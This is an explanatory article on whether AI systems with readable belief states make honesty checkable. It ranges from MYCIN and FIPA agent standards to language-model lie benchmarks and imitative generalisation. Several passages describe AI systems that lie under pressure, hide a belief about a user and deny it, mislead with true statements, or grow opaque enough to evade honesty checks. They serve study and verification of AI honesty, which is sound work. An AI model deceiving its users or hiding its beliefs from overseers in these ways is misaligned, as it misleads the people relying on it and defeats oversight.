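# AI systems with explicit belief states, and whether they make honesty checkable

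## Honesty, belief and what an explicit belief state is

An AI system has an explicit belief state when it stores its beliefs in a form that people can read and query. The store may be a set of if-then rules, a list of sentences in a logical language, or a probabilistic model that gives a probability for each event it covers. Most AI systems in use today have no such store. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, holds what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can simply look up what the model takes to be true.

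A system is honest when what it asserts agrees with what it believes, so checking its honesty requires knowing both, and its beliefs are usually unknown. If a system stores its beliefs in a readable form and draws its answers from them, a checker might only need to work out what the stored beliefs imply and see whether the released answer agrees. Engineers have built systems with readable beliefs since the 1970s. The idea has returned in guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that seeks mathematical proof of what a system will do, and in Scientist AI, a design for a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals of its own. How much this comparison proves about a system's honesty depends on what counts as a belief.

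### Honesty, truth and calibration

An honest statement can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of a man who tells someone that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The enemy has none, but the man believes it does, so he is not lying. A dishonest statement can also be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is with his cousins, but the man really is in the cemetery.

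In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) defined these distinctions for machines. A system is honest if it asserts only what it believes, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it asserts only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs may assert falsehoods. If a system gains from saying something false and must pass an honesty check, it can pass by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. Partly for this reason, they preferred truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI systems. They allowed that some types of AI might be easier to certify as honest than others, and a system with readable beliefs is an obvious candidate.

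Calibration differs from honesty because it is a property of many statements taken together. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) sets out the usual measure, which compares each level of stated confidence with the share of claims at that level that proved right, then averages the gaps. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while misreporting her belief every day. If she believes, with good reason, that the chance of rain is 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half, but always announces 50%, her announcements are calibrated because it rains on half the days. A colleague who sincerely announces 90% on days when it rains only 60% of the time is honest but badly calibrated, even though it does rain on most of the days when he says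 it probably will.

A model's answers alone cannot show whether it is lying or honestly mistaken, because the same sentence could be either. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) consider a language model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe that the sky is green. Or it may have learned the reply as a reflex, with no belief either way. Prompting can cause a similar problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) showed that an instruction meant to induce a lie sometimes appears to change what the model believes.

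The common workaround is to ask again when the model has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,500 cases, questioning them in each case once under pressure to state a falsehood and three times in neutral terms. It treated consistent neutral answers as the model's belief and counted an answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. None of the 30 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were if anything less honest (−0.60), which is good evidence that honesty and accuracy are separate properties in practice too. But the test infers belief only from other answers, so a model that kept up the same falsehood in the neutral conversations too would be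 scored as honest but mistaken. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

### A bridge and its alarm

For example, an AI system might monitor a bridge that has an automatic alarm. The system explicitly stores the beliefs that the bridge has a fault with probability 0.02, and that the alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.05 if there is not.

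The fault is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that the system must infer from something else, here the alarm. The starting figure of 0.02 is the prior. When the alarm sounds, the system should move from the prior to the posterior, the probability that follows once it has taken the data into account. The calculation has four steps:

1. A fault and an alarm together have probability 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018.
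2. No fault and an alarm together have probability 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049.
3. An alarm, from whatever cause, has probability 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067.
4. The share of that 0.067 that comes from real faults is 0.018/0.067, or about 0.27.

Many people expect a higher number from an alarm that catches nine faults in ten. The reason it stays low is that sound bridges are so common. Of 10,000 such bridges, 200 have a fault and set off 180 alarms, while the 9,800 sound ones set off 490. If the alarm stays silent, the same arithmetic gives 0.002/0.933, roughly 0.002. (The 2026 statement of the Scientist AI case, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, uses the same apparatus, with P_0 for the prior and P_n for the posterior after n pieces of data.)

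The three stored numbers and the knowledge that faults trigger the alarm, not the other way round, make up a very small world model. A world model is a representation from which a system can compute how likely events are, including the effects of actions. If a maintenance crew disconnects the alarm, its silence is not evidence about the bridge, and the probability of a fault stays at 0.02. Silence from a working alarm would have lowered it to 0.002. A record of only how often faults and silences coincide is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

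### Output match, accuracy, completeness

Call the stored model M. For a question y in context x, write P_M(y | x) for the probability that M implies. An answer q matches M within a tolerance e if

|q − P_M(y | x)| ≤ e.

This is output match. Suppose y is "the bridge has a fault" and x is "the alarm has sounded", and M implies a probability of about 0.27 for y given x. With a tolerance of 0.01, an answer of 0.05 fails because it is about 0.22 too low. An answer of 0.27 passes, even if the bridge turns out to have no fault, as would happen with about 73 in 100 bridges whose alarm has sounded. The checker only has to subtract one number from the other and doesn't need to work out the system's motives.

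Output match also detects errors that calibration misses. If M's numbers are right, 2% of bridges have faults, so a system that answered 0.02 for every bridge, whether or not the alarm sounded, would be perfectly calibrated. It would still fail the comparison both after an alarm and after a silence. But with a tolerance of 0.01, an answer of exactly zero passes after a silence, even though M's probability of a fault is then about 1 in 470. For rare disasters, a checker would want a much smaller tolerance, or would compare ratios.

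Researchers have tried nearly the same subtraction on language models, where it works less well. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of a model's written reasoning as 1 − |D − C|, where D is how decisive the wording sounds and C is the model's internal confidence. No one can measure C directly, so the paper estimates it in three ways: from the network's internal activity, from the probabilities the model gave to each next word, and from how consistently it repeated a step when made to generate it again. For the model QwQ-32B on a set of hard expert questions, these estimates averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 respectively, while the decisiveness of the wording averaged 0.55. The model therefore understated its confidence by an average of 0.27, 0.06 or 0.15, depending on the estimate, whereas everyone who computes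 M gets the same number.

Output match does not show whether M is accurate. Accuracy is agreement between beliefs and the world, which for a probabilistic model means that its probabilities fit how often things happen. Suppose the alarm goes off on 20% of sound bridges, not 5%. The right answer after an alarm is then 0.018/0.214, or about 0.08. A system that still answers 0.27 is honest, because it reports what its model implies, but its answer is about three times too high. Strategic delusion would also produce reports that match a wrong model. An operator who wants reassuring answers can leave the reporting alone and change the stored 0.9 to 0.1. The model then implies about 0.04, and the system passes the output match test by reporting 0.04. Someone reading the model might notice the odd figure, but otherwise only outside evidence, such as inspection records, could expose the change.

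Suppose the system has a second component, a neural network that reads vibration sensors on the deck and routes the system's own repair robots. After the alarm, it keeps the robots off the span, which makes sense only if the probability of a fault is around 0.9. That figure appears nowhere in M, and when asked about the bridge, the system still answers 0.27. The answer matches M, and M may even be accurate for someone who knows only that the alarm has sounded. But the system uses better information to route its own robots than it gives the people about to drive across.

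The system fails the completeness requirement, which is that the explicit belief state includes every belief relevant to the answer that any part of the system holds. Finding this gap is difficult, but repairing it afterwards would be easy. To raise the probability of a fault from 0.27 to 0.9, the vibration reading, taken as evidence separate from the alarm, would have to be 24.5 times as likely on a faulty bridge as on a sound one, and the designers could write that ratio into M.

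Philosophers would disagree about whether this system believes 0.27 or 0.9. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), representationalists hold that believing something means, in the central cases, having a suitable representation of it in the mind, while dispositionalists look to the pattern of actual and potential behaviour. A representationalist could cite the stored 0.27, and a dispositionalist could cite the robots' detour as evidence for 0.9. Evans and colleagues expected a good method of ascribing beliefs to AI to meet both demands. The beliefs should predict what the system does where it acts competently, and they should correspond to the computations that cause its behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also counts use among its criteria. By these tests, 0.9 is at least as good a candidate for the system's belief as 0.27. Evans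 and colleagues also describe a human version, in which a company spokesperson sincerely tells the public something that her colleagues know to be false. One might well say that the company has lied, even though she has not.

Cooney and colleagues trained language models to hold a hidden belief about the user's sex. One of these models used feminine endings when it translated a user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when the user asked directly, it denied having any information about their sex. In this case, the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. Without that reasoning, an observer would have had only the grammar as evidence.

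Three questions, then, apply to any design that promises checkable honesty:

- Output match: does the released answer equal what the explicit belief state implies, within the stated tolerance?
- Accuracy: do the beliefs in that state agree with the world?
- Completeness: does any other part of the system hold a relevant belief that the state leaves out?

Output match, accuracy and completeness need very different evidence. We can check output match by arithmetic, at least when the model is small, and accuracy by testing the model against what happens. Completeness is a claim that something is absent from the entire system, so passing the other two tests on a million questions would not establish it.

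### Premises without their consequences

Even M, which is small, contains only 0.02, 0.9 and 0.05, and 0.27 has to be calculated from them. Larger stores of belief leave far more values to be calculated, which raises a difficult question about what such a system believes before it has calculated them.

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, formalized the gap. In the main model of belief at the time, developed by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, an agent believes whatever holds in every possible world compatible with its beliefs. Anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic therefore believes every theorem, an unwelcome result called logical omniscience. Levesque kept this model for what he called implicit belief, which includes everything that follows from what the agent holds. For explicit belief he used a weaker logic that replaces complete worlds with partial situations,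 which may leave a sentence undecided or support both the sentence and its negation. In this logic a system can explicitly believe both p and "if p then q" without explicitly believing q. Later logicians have more often treated explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, regards that account as standard and seeks to replace it.

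Levesque's word "implicit" covers two things that matter differently for honesty, and the *Belief* entry has an example of each. A person who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, without storing each of these beliefs separately. These further beliefs are undrawn consequences of the first. The second example is a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although no line of its code contains that policy or anything from which one could quickly derive it. The vibration component is closer to this second example. The term "implicit belief" should be kept for this second sense, meaning information that shapes a system's behaviour but is not stored in its explicit belief state. Given enough computation, reasoning from M can recover any of its undrawn consequences, but it cannot recover the 0.9.

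Is a system dishonest if it denies something that follows from its beliefs but that it has never inferred? Suppose a maintenance system stores three sentences: every bridge on the northern line has type-K bolts, type-K bolts crack below −20 °C, and Mill Bridge is on the northern line. A driver asks whether the bolts on Mill Bridge will crack at −25 °C. The system has never combined the three sentences, and it answers no.

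Under the traditional definition, a speaker lies only if they believe the statement is false. The system had formed no belief that "no" was false, so by this definition it did not lie. Some philosophers think the definition is too narrow. They say that anyone who flatly asserts something they do not believe is lying, even if they have no opinion on the matter. The system stored nothing in favour of "no", so by this standard the denial was dishonest. It was also dishonest under the definition in *Truthful AI*, which bars a system from asserting anything it does not believe. This stricter standard seems better for machines, because under the traditional definition a system could stay honest by never reasoning about awkward subjects. A system can also meet the stricter standard by replying that it has not worked the matter out. Missing a two-step deduction still differs from missing a theorem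 that would take a year to prove, but nobody has found a sharp line between them.

Output match compares a system's answer with P_M(y | x), the probability its model implies, whether or not anyone has computed it. A system that answers 0.02 after the alarm because it ran out of time to update therefore fails, just as a liar would. A failure shows that the answer departs from the model, but not why or whether the system is to blame. To run the test, the checker must be able to compute P_M(y | x), which takes a minute with three numbers but may be infeasible with thousands of latent variables.

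## 1970s to 2000s: expert systems and software agents with written beliefs

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. MYCIN was an early expert system, a program that reasons with rules supplied by human specialists. Under one of its rules, an organism that is round and gram-negative (it does not keep the dye in a standard laboratory stain) is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8. A certainty factor showed how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion, and 1.0 meant the conclusion was definite.

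The designers chose simple, uniform rules partly so that doctors could follow the reasoning. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) says that the Bayesian diagnosis programs common at the time did not try to capture an expert's steps, and that their users found them hard to understand.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules for inferring its identity, tried to establish each rule's conditions, and treated every unsettled condition as a new goal. When it needed a fact about the patient, it prompted the doctor for it. It recorded this process in a "history tree", in which each node contained a goal, the rules tried for it, and why any had failed.

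*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN printed, in English, the rule it was trying to apply, Rule 37. MYCIN had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection had also begun outside hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae family. A second WHY moved one level up the reasoning tree to Rule 3, which used the family to work out the organism's identity.

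The HOW command moved down the tree instead. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, the program cited Rule 27, which gave that conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8 and gave 0.2 to the organism being one that cannot tolerate oxygen. When the doctor asked how it knew the gram stain, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

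The team had built every rule out of a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English sentence template attached, so the program could translate any rule, including new ones. The explanation and the conclusion therefore came from the same stored object, and a doctor who read Rule 37 on the screen was reading the rule MYCIN had used. This design nearly guaranteed output match. The exception was the code that decided which rule to try next. The explanation routines did not read that code but relied on a description of it that programmers had written into them by hand. If the programmers had changed one without the other, MYCIN could have given a false account of why it had skipped a rule.

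MYCIN's WHY command also showed only which rule needed the fact and what that rule would conclude. A doctor could not find out from the program why the rule itself was correct.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, ran into this limit when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. He published his analysis in 1983. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of that article, examines a rule about alcoholism and meningitis with five conditions:

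1. The infection that requires therapy is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is evidence that the cause is pneumococcus (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

MYCIN checked the rule's conditions in order and asked the doctor a question only when it reached a condition it could not settle. A six-year-old failed the fourth condition, so MYCIN never asked whether the child drank. Swapping the last two conditions would not change the conclusions MYCIN reached from the same facts, but it would first ask whether the six-year-old was an alcoholic. The belief that young children are not alcoholics shaped what MYCIN did, although no rule stated it.

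Someone reading the rule would have trouble recovering that belief. The rule states the age limit, but the limit could equally be a medical claim that alcoholism leads to this kind of meningitis only in adults. Clancey called such conditions screening clauses and pointed out that the team had treated them inconsistently, because they had written some of the same kind of knowledge as proper rules, for instance that a patient who has had no surgery has had no heart surgery.

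The order of the first three conditions encoded a strategy. "Meningitis" comes before "bacterial", so MYCIN determined whether the patient had meningitis before it determined what kind. About 40 rules began the same way, so the program worked from general diseases to specific ones, as a textbook classification would. But the knowledge base did not contain that classification, or even the statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

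Other regularities in MYCIN's behaviour did not reflect beliefs. The program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order they had been typed in. In one consultation it asked whether the patient lived in crowded conditions before asking about recent heavy drinking, but this order did not show that its authors thought crowding the more important risk. An observer who relied on behaviour alone would therefore infer beliefs that nobody had put there, and reading only the rules would not reveal all the beliefs at work in MYCIN.

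Clancey's best-known example, the tetracycline rule, has a different gap. The rule forbids this antibiotic for children under eight because it settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Doctors knew this reason, but MYCIN did not contain it in any form, even in the order of the rule's conditions. The explicit belief state was therefore complete on this point, since no other part of the system held the missing belief. But the omission made MYCIN's advice worse in unusual cases. A doctor who knows the reason can decide that black teeth are better than death from an infection and prescribe the drug anyway. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example, a rule for combining two antibiotics that leaves out the fact that the drugs strengthen each other's effect.

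In rules about causes, the certainty factor combined the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment, so it was not purely a measure of belief. A factor of 0.4 might mean that an organism was fairly likely, or that it was less likely but very dangerous to leave untreated. A checker could confirm that a reported 0.4 matched the stored value and still not know how probable the experts thought the organism was.

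MYCIN had done well in several formal evaluations, and these gaps had not stopped it from giving good advice. Clancey found them when he used the rules for teaching, which required answers to questions that never came up in a consultation. He then rebuilt the rule base as NEOMYCIN, which stated the classification of diseases and the strategy separately. This took many hours with the original authors, who had to help him work out what each condition was for. In the bridge example, the designers could repair the gap by adding one ratio because they already knew which ratio was missing.

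A decade later, Clancey (1993) doubted the distinction itself. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he asked in what sense a written rule about age and drinking would be more explicit than the order of two conditions, since MYCIN did not understand what alcoholism is. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now thought it showed only the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

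This objection matters less for checking honesty than for claims about machine understanding, because people can read, query and dispute a written rule whether or not the program understands it. But it is relevant to what the labels mean. As the MYCIN team added rules, they stretched the term "significance" to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. The program worked as well as before, but anyone who took the label at face value would have misread the rules. Neural networks can have a more serious form of this problem, called leakage, in which a readable layer carries information that its labels don't describe.

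### A sincerity condition for software agents

MYCIN exchanged information only with people, but by the 1990s researchers wanted programs from different companies to exchange information and requests, which required a common language. Singh (1998) traces the first widely shared one, KQML, to an American defence research programme of the late 1980s. In a KQML message, agent A might tell agent B that it is raining. The meaning of such messages presupposed that A had a "virtual" knowledge base, so other agents could treat A as if it stored beliefs, however its programmers had built it.

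The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, went further and made belief a condition of sending a message. In the standard that FIPA (2002) adopted, agent i may inform agent j of a proposition φ only if

B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ).

B_i φ means that the sender i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that the receiver j believes either φ or its negation, and Uif_j φ means that j is uncertain but leans one way. The sender must believe what it says and must not already think that the receiver has an opinion about it. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe φ too, written B_j φ.

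The first part, B_i φ, is a sincerity condition. It applies to more than statements of fact, because FIPA defined many other messages in terms of "inform". Agreeing to a request, for example, means informing the other agent that one intends to carry it out, so an agent that agrees without believing it has this intention breaks the same condition as an agent that lies about a fact. The receiver of an "inform" message may conclude that the sender believes the content. According to the standard, whether the receiver should also believe it depends on its trust in the sender's sincerity and reliability, which correspond to honesty and accuracy.

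This standard has no degrees of belief. After an alarm, the bridge monitor assigns a probability of 0.27 to a fault, so it believes neither that the bridge has a fault nor that it has none, and it could not inform a driver of either. It could still inform the driver that the probability is 0.27.

The logic behind B_i also assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent and, like Levesque's implicit beliefs, include all their consequences. The maintenance system would therefore violate the condition by denying that the bolts on Mill Bridge will crack, even though it had never deduced that they will. The logic also gives every agent perfect knowledge of its own beliefs, so it cannot describe a system in which one component relies on a probability of 0.9 while the component that answers questions has 0.27. FIPA's definition of an agent assumes completeness.

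FIPA did not say how anyone could enforce the condition. In a footnote, it acknowledged that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but treated such cases as out of scope. In an annex, it acknowledged that the standard does not solve the problem of testing whether a given program conforms. The same annex permits an agent's goals and intentions to exist only "implicitly in the call stack and programming assumptions" of an ordinary program. In practice, developers could send "inform" messages without representing beliefs at all. JADE, a widely used platform for building such agents, did not explicitly take the meaning of messages into account, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*. At its basic level, the add-on checked such things as whether an "inform" message contained a proposition and not an action, but this did not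 establish whether the sender believed the proposition.

### What it takes to check the condition

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge asked what an outsider would need in order to test an agent's sincerity. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, counted the meaning of a language as verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. His framework consists of the agents' programs, the states that their memories can be in, the messages, and a rule that translates each message into a condition on its sender. For "inform", the observer has to establish that

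in every reachable state s in which i sends inform(j, φ), B_i φ is true in s.

The program's code determines when it sends the message, but not whether B_i φ is true. FIPA's logic, like Hintikka's, defines belief by possible worlds, and nothing in an ordinary Java program specifies which worlds are compatible with its beliefs. Two observers could assign different sets of worlds to the same program and disagree about whether it believes φ, without either making a mistake.

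A verifiable condition therefore needs a rule for determining a program's beliefs from its states. One option is to have the program keep a list of sentences and count exactly those as its beliefs. Another, common in the theory of distributed computing, uses the program's whole memory. Under this definition, a program knows φ if φ is true in every reachable state of the world in which its memory is the same as it is now.

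Either definition turns the sincerity condition into a problem for model checking, a technique that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that violates a stated requirement. Suppose a simple bridge monitor has one bit of memory, which copies the alarm. When the bit is 1, the monitor adds "fault" to its list of beliefs and sends the message "fault". Since the alarm can be wrong in both directions, there are four states:

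| Bridge | Alarm | Bit | Message | "Fault" on the list? | Fault in every state with this bit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | On | 1 | "Fault" | Yes | No |
| No fault | On | 1 | "Fault" | Yes | No |
| Fault | Off | 0 | None | No | No |
| No fault | Off | 0 | None | No | No |

If the list defines the monitor's beliefs, the monitor is sincere, because "fault" is on the list in both states in which it sends the message. If its whole memory defines them, the monitor fails the sincerity test, and the model checker would produce the second row as a counterexample. The second test is harder to pass because it requires knowledge, and nobody can know something false. It therefore tests accuracy as well as honesty, while the first tests only honesty.

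But the whole-memory definition can catch a false report that the list misses. Suppose the monitor has a second bit, which a vibration sensor sets to 1 only when there is a fault. The monitor ignores this bit, and whenever the alarm is off, it announces "no fault" and adds "no fault" to its list, so it passes the first test. It fails the second test because the bridge has a fault in every state where the alarm is off and the vibration bit is 1, so by this definition the monitor knows about the fault while denying it. For a program this small, an exhaustive search can check completeness. The definition is too broad, though, since it counts facts that sit in memory without affecting anything the program does, along with all their consequences.

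Wooldridge presented a language whose meaning he had designed for verification in *Verifying That Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999). He used techniques from the study of reactive systems (programs that run continuously and respond to their surroundings) to show that a simple example system conformed to the language. He developed the 1998 paper's argument further in *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages* (2000).

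The method requires the program's code, a definition of belief that applies to the program, and a correct model of its surroundings, since the table would look different if false alarms were impossible. The number of states also doubles with every bit of memory, so 30 bits give about a billion states and 300 bits give about 2 × 10^90. Model checkers have ways of treating many states as one, but they cannot enumerate every state of a large program. The method doesn't work for an agent on another company's server, because the checker cannot see its code. In practice it doesn't work for a neural network either, because a network has no list of beliefs. The whole-memory definition could be applied to one in theory, but nobody could search its states or write down a model of everything its output describes.

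### Public commitments instead of private beliefs

Singh concluded in 1998 that the standards were wrong to define public messages by the sender's private beliefs, which other parties cannot test. He proposed to focus on how agents interact instead of what each agent represents internally. If "inform" creates a commitment that makes the sender answerable to the receiver for the truth of the content, then anyone with a record of the messages can look for broken commitments. They don't need to inspect the agents' internals, and companies can build the agents however they like.

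This is a strong argument for open markets, where the agents belong to competitors who will not share their code. Evans and colleagues used similar reasoning to prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for AI. But checking commitments only shows whether statements were true, so an observer cannot tell a liar from an agent that was honestly mistaken. Sartre's prisoner, who told the truth by accident, would have kept his commitment. The sender could also commit to believing what it says, but checking that would again require access to its beliefs.

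Commitments also provide no protection until somebody discovers the facts. If the monitor reports "no fault", an inspection can show that it was wrong, perhaps after the bridge has fallen. If it reports a probability of 0.27, the observer would need inspection results for many bridges to show that it was wrong. For latent variables that nobody ever observes, the commitment might never be tested. An auditor can check an answer against stored beliefs before it goes out. Whether those beliefs are private depends on the system. People cannot inspect each other's beliefs directly, but the owner of a program with a readable belief store can give an auditor access to it. A regulator who can demand access therefore has less reason than a trading partner to settle for commitments.

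### Programming agents that lie

A belief-desire-intention agent stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has adopted as separate data structures. AgentSpeak is a programming language for writing such agents. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) defines what happens when an AgentSpeak agent receives a message. The paper starts from the problem that there is in general no way to attribute mental states to arbitrary programs. This problem does not arise in AgentSpeak, because an agent believes a sentence if the sentence is in its belief base or follows from the belief base by the stored rules.

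An agent with a readable belief base can still lie. An AgentSpeak plan can include an instruction to tell another agent φ, and the language does not require φ to be among the sender's beliefs, so a programmer can write a lie in one line. To rule out lies, someone must either add a check that runs when the agent sends a message or prove beforehand that the program never sends an insincere one. Such a proof is feasible for small agents. Dennis and Farwer's *Gwendolen* describes a belief-desire-intention language whose programs run on Java classes intended for model checking. The paper is not about lying, but a model checker can test properties such as "the agent never informs anyone of φ unless φ is in its belief base."

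*Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2018) describes agents programmed to be dishonest. It defines three kinds of dishonesty by what the sender believes. An agent lies if it asserts something it believes to be false, in order to make the receiver believe it. It bullshits, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, if it asserts something it believes to be neither true nor false. It deceives if it uses a model of the receiver's reasoning to lead the receiver to a false conclusion.

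A comparison with the belief base catches lies and bullshit, since in both cases the asserted sentence is missing from the sender's beliefs. It can miss deception, because a sender can mislead with sentences it believes. Suppose a driver asks the bridge monitor whether it is safe to cross. The monitor believes that there is a fault and that a maintenance crew has disconnected the alarm, but it replies that the alarm is silent. The reply is true and the monitor believes it, so it passes the output match test, but the driver will conclude that the bridge is sound.

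To catch this, a checker would have to look at the monitor's goals as well as its beliefs. Belief-desire-intention agents store their goals too, so the checker might find a goal such as "the driver believes there is no fault". But a programmer could leave that goal out and write a plan that mentions the silent alarm whenever a driver asks about safety. The purpose would then be implicit in the choice of plan, much as MYCIN's strategy was implicit in the order of its conditions, and the agent's stored beliefs and goals would not reveal it.

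## 2020 to 2023: attempts to read or write down what a learned model believes

Programmers wrote MYCIN's rules and the belief bases of AgentSpeak agents, so a checker knew where to look for a belief. By 2020, the most capable question-answering systems were language models, and nobody had written any beliefs into them. Training adjusts a model's weights until it predicts text well. Each fact it learns is spread across many weights that also encode other facts, so a checker has no single place to look.

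The checker can still question the model, but the answers may not form a consistent belief. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) reproduced a real exchange in which a model agreed that oxygen is colourless but gave its colour as blue. The model also named oxygen as the gas that plants produce, then gave that gas's colour as green. To judge whether "green" was a lie, the checker would first have to know what colour the model believed oxygen to be, and the model had given three different answers.

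### A standard that does without beliefs

Evans and colleagues thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They therefore defined an AI lie without mentioning belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. By this definition, a sales chatbot trained on which messages lead to purchases could lie even if it had no beliefs.

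Evans and colleagues also saw that a rule against dishonesty could reward opacity. A developer who wanted a system to lie could make it so hard to interpret that nobody could show what it believed. Training could produce the same result without any bad intention, if lying freely earned a system more reward and it learned to get around the honesty check. Regulators could certify only designs with readable beliefs, but this might be expensive and rule out many useful designs, so fewer developers would take part. Evans and colleagues still thought that honesty certification could be part of a broader scheme.

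They mainly proposed banning "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. If a bridge monitor reports "no fault", the judge asks whether the readings available to the monitor made a fault likely, and can ignore what the monitor believed and why it made the report. Users could also ask a truthful system whether a trusted third party would call its previous statement misleading. This might expose the monitor that mentioned the silent alarm but not that a crew had disconnected it.

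The proposal needs a judge who can tell which statements are likely to be false. Evans and colleagues compared people judging a much more capable AI to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. When a system knows more than its judges, they must find out what it knows to decide whether it was negligent. Truthfulness is the easier standard while people can check the facts themselves, but applying it to the most capable systems requires uncovering their hidden beliefs.

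### Searching for beliefs that people can read

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a method he called "learning the prior", which would make a model's beliefs readable from the start. Developers would search for a text, z, that people find plausible and that explains the data, rather than train a network and then try to work out what it had learned. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version with an example about dog breeds.

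Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs, D, is standing on snow, while some huskies in the photographs still to be labelled are on grass. An ordinary network may learn that a white lower half means "husky". This rule fits D as well as the correct one does, but it fails on grass. People would reject the rule even if they had never heard of huskies, because they know that breed names refer to dogs and not to the ground. The method uses their judgement in four steps:

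1. People rate how plausible various candidate texts are. One might describe a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. A network learns to predict these ratings, written P_H(z).
2. People see a photograph x and a candidate text z, and judge how likely each label y would be if z were true. A second network learns to predict these judgements, written P_H(y | x, z).
3. A search looks for the text that maximises log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all the labelled photographs in D. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people rate some of these too, and the two networks train on the new ratings.
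4. People use the winning text to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final network learns to imitate them on the rest.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the third step is Bayes' rule with human judgement as the prior. If people find the snow rule a thousand times less plausible than the description of a wolf-like dog, it scores higher only if it explains the data more than a thousand times better. The two explain D equally well, so the snow rule scores lower. The networks only imitate people on the kind of material they trained on, and people reasoning with z make the step from snow to grass.

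If this worked, z would be an explicit belief state. A checker could give z and a photograph to someone new, ask for a probability, and compare it with the system's answer. People could also read z and dispute it. A network that gives a prediction and a separate explanation may have used quite different reasoning to reach the prediction, whereas here the labels come from people who reason from z.

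The final network only imitates those people, so it still needs testing. If it gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10N, it has about a 90% chance of giving none in a test of N questions.

A larger problem is the length of z. To compete with an ordinary network, z must contain roughly everything useful that the network would have learned. One person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words. Barnes hoped that AI assistants could find the passages relevant to each question. Another idea was to have a network store the text and produce any passage on request, but then the beliefs would again be stored inside a network. Nobody would read most of z in either case.

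Some knowledge may not fit into words. Telling dog breeds apart is already hard to describe, and Barnes thought it much less clear how written instructions could convey what a network learns about how proteins fold. She therefore considered making z a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". With such notes, a blind person could label photographs by checking which parts were active. But mislabeling the snow detector as a husky detector would fit D just as well as labeling it correctly. To catch the error, people would have to notice that the supposed husky detector responds without any signal from ears, tail or coat. Barnes called the scheme more a research proposal than an algorithm.

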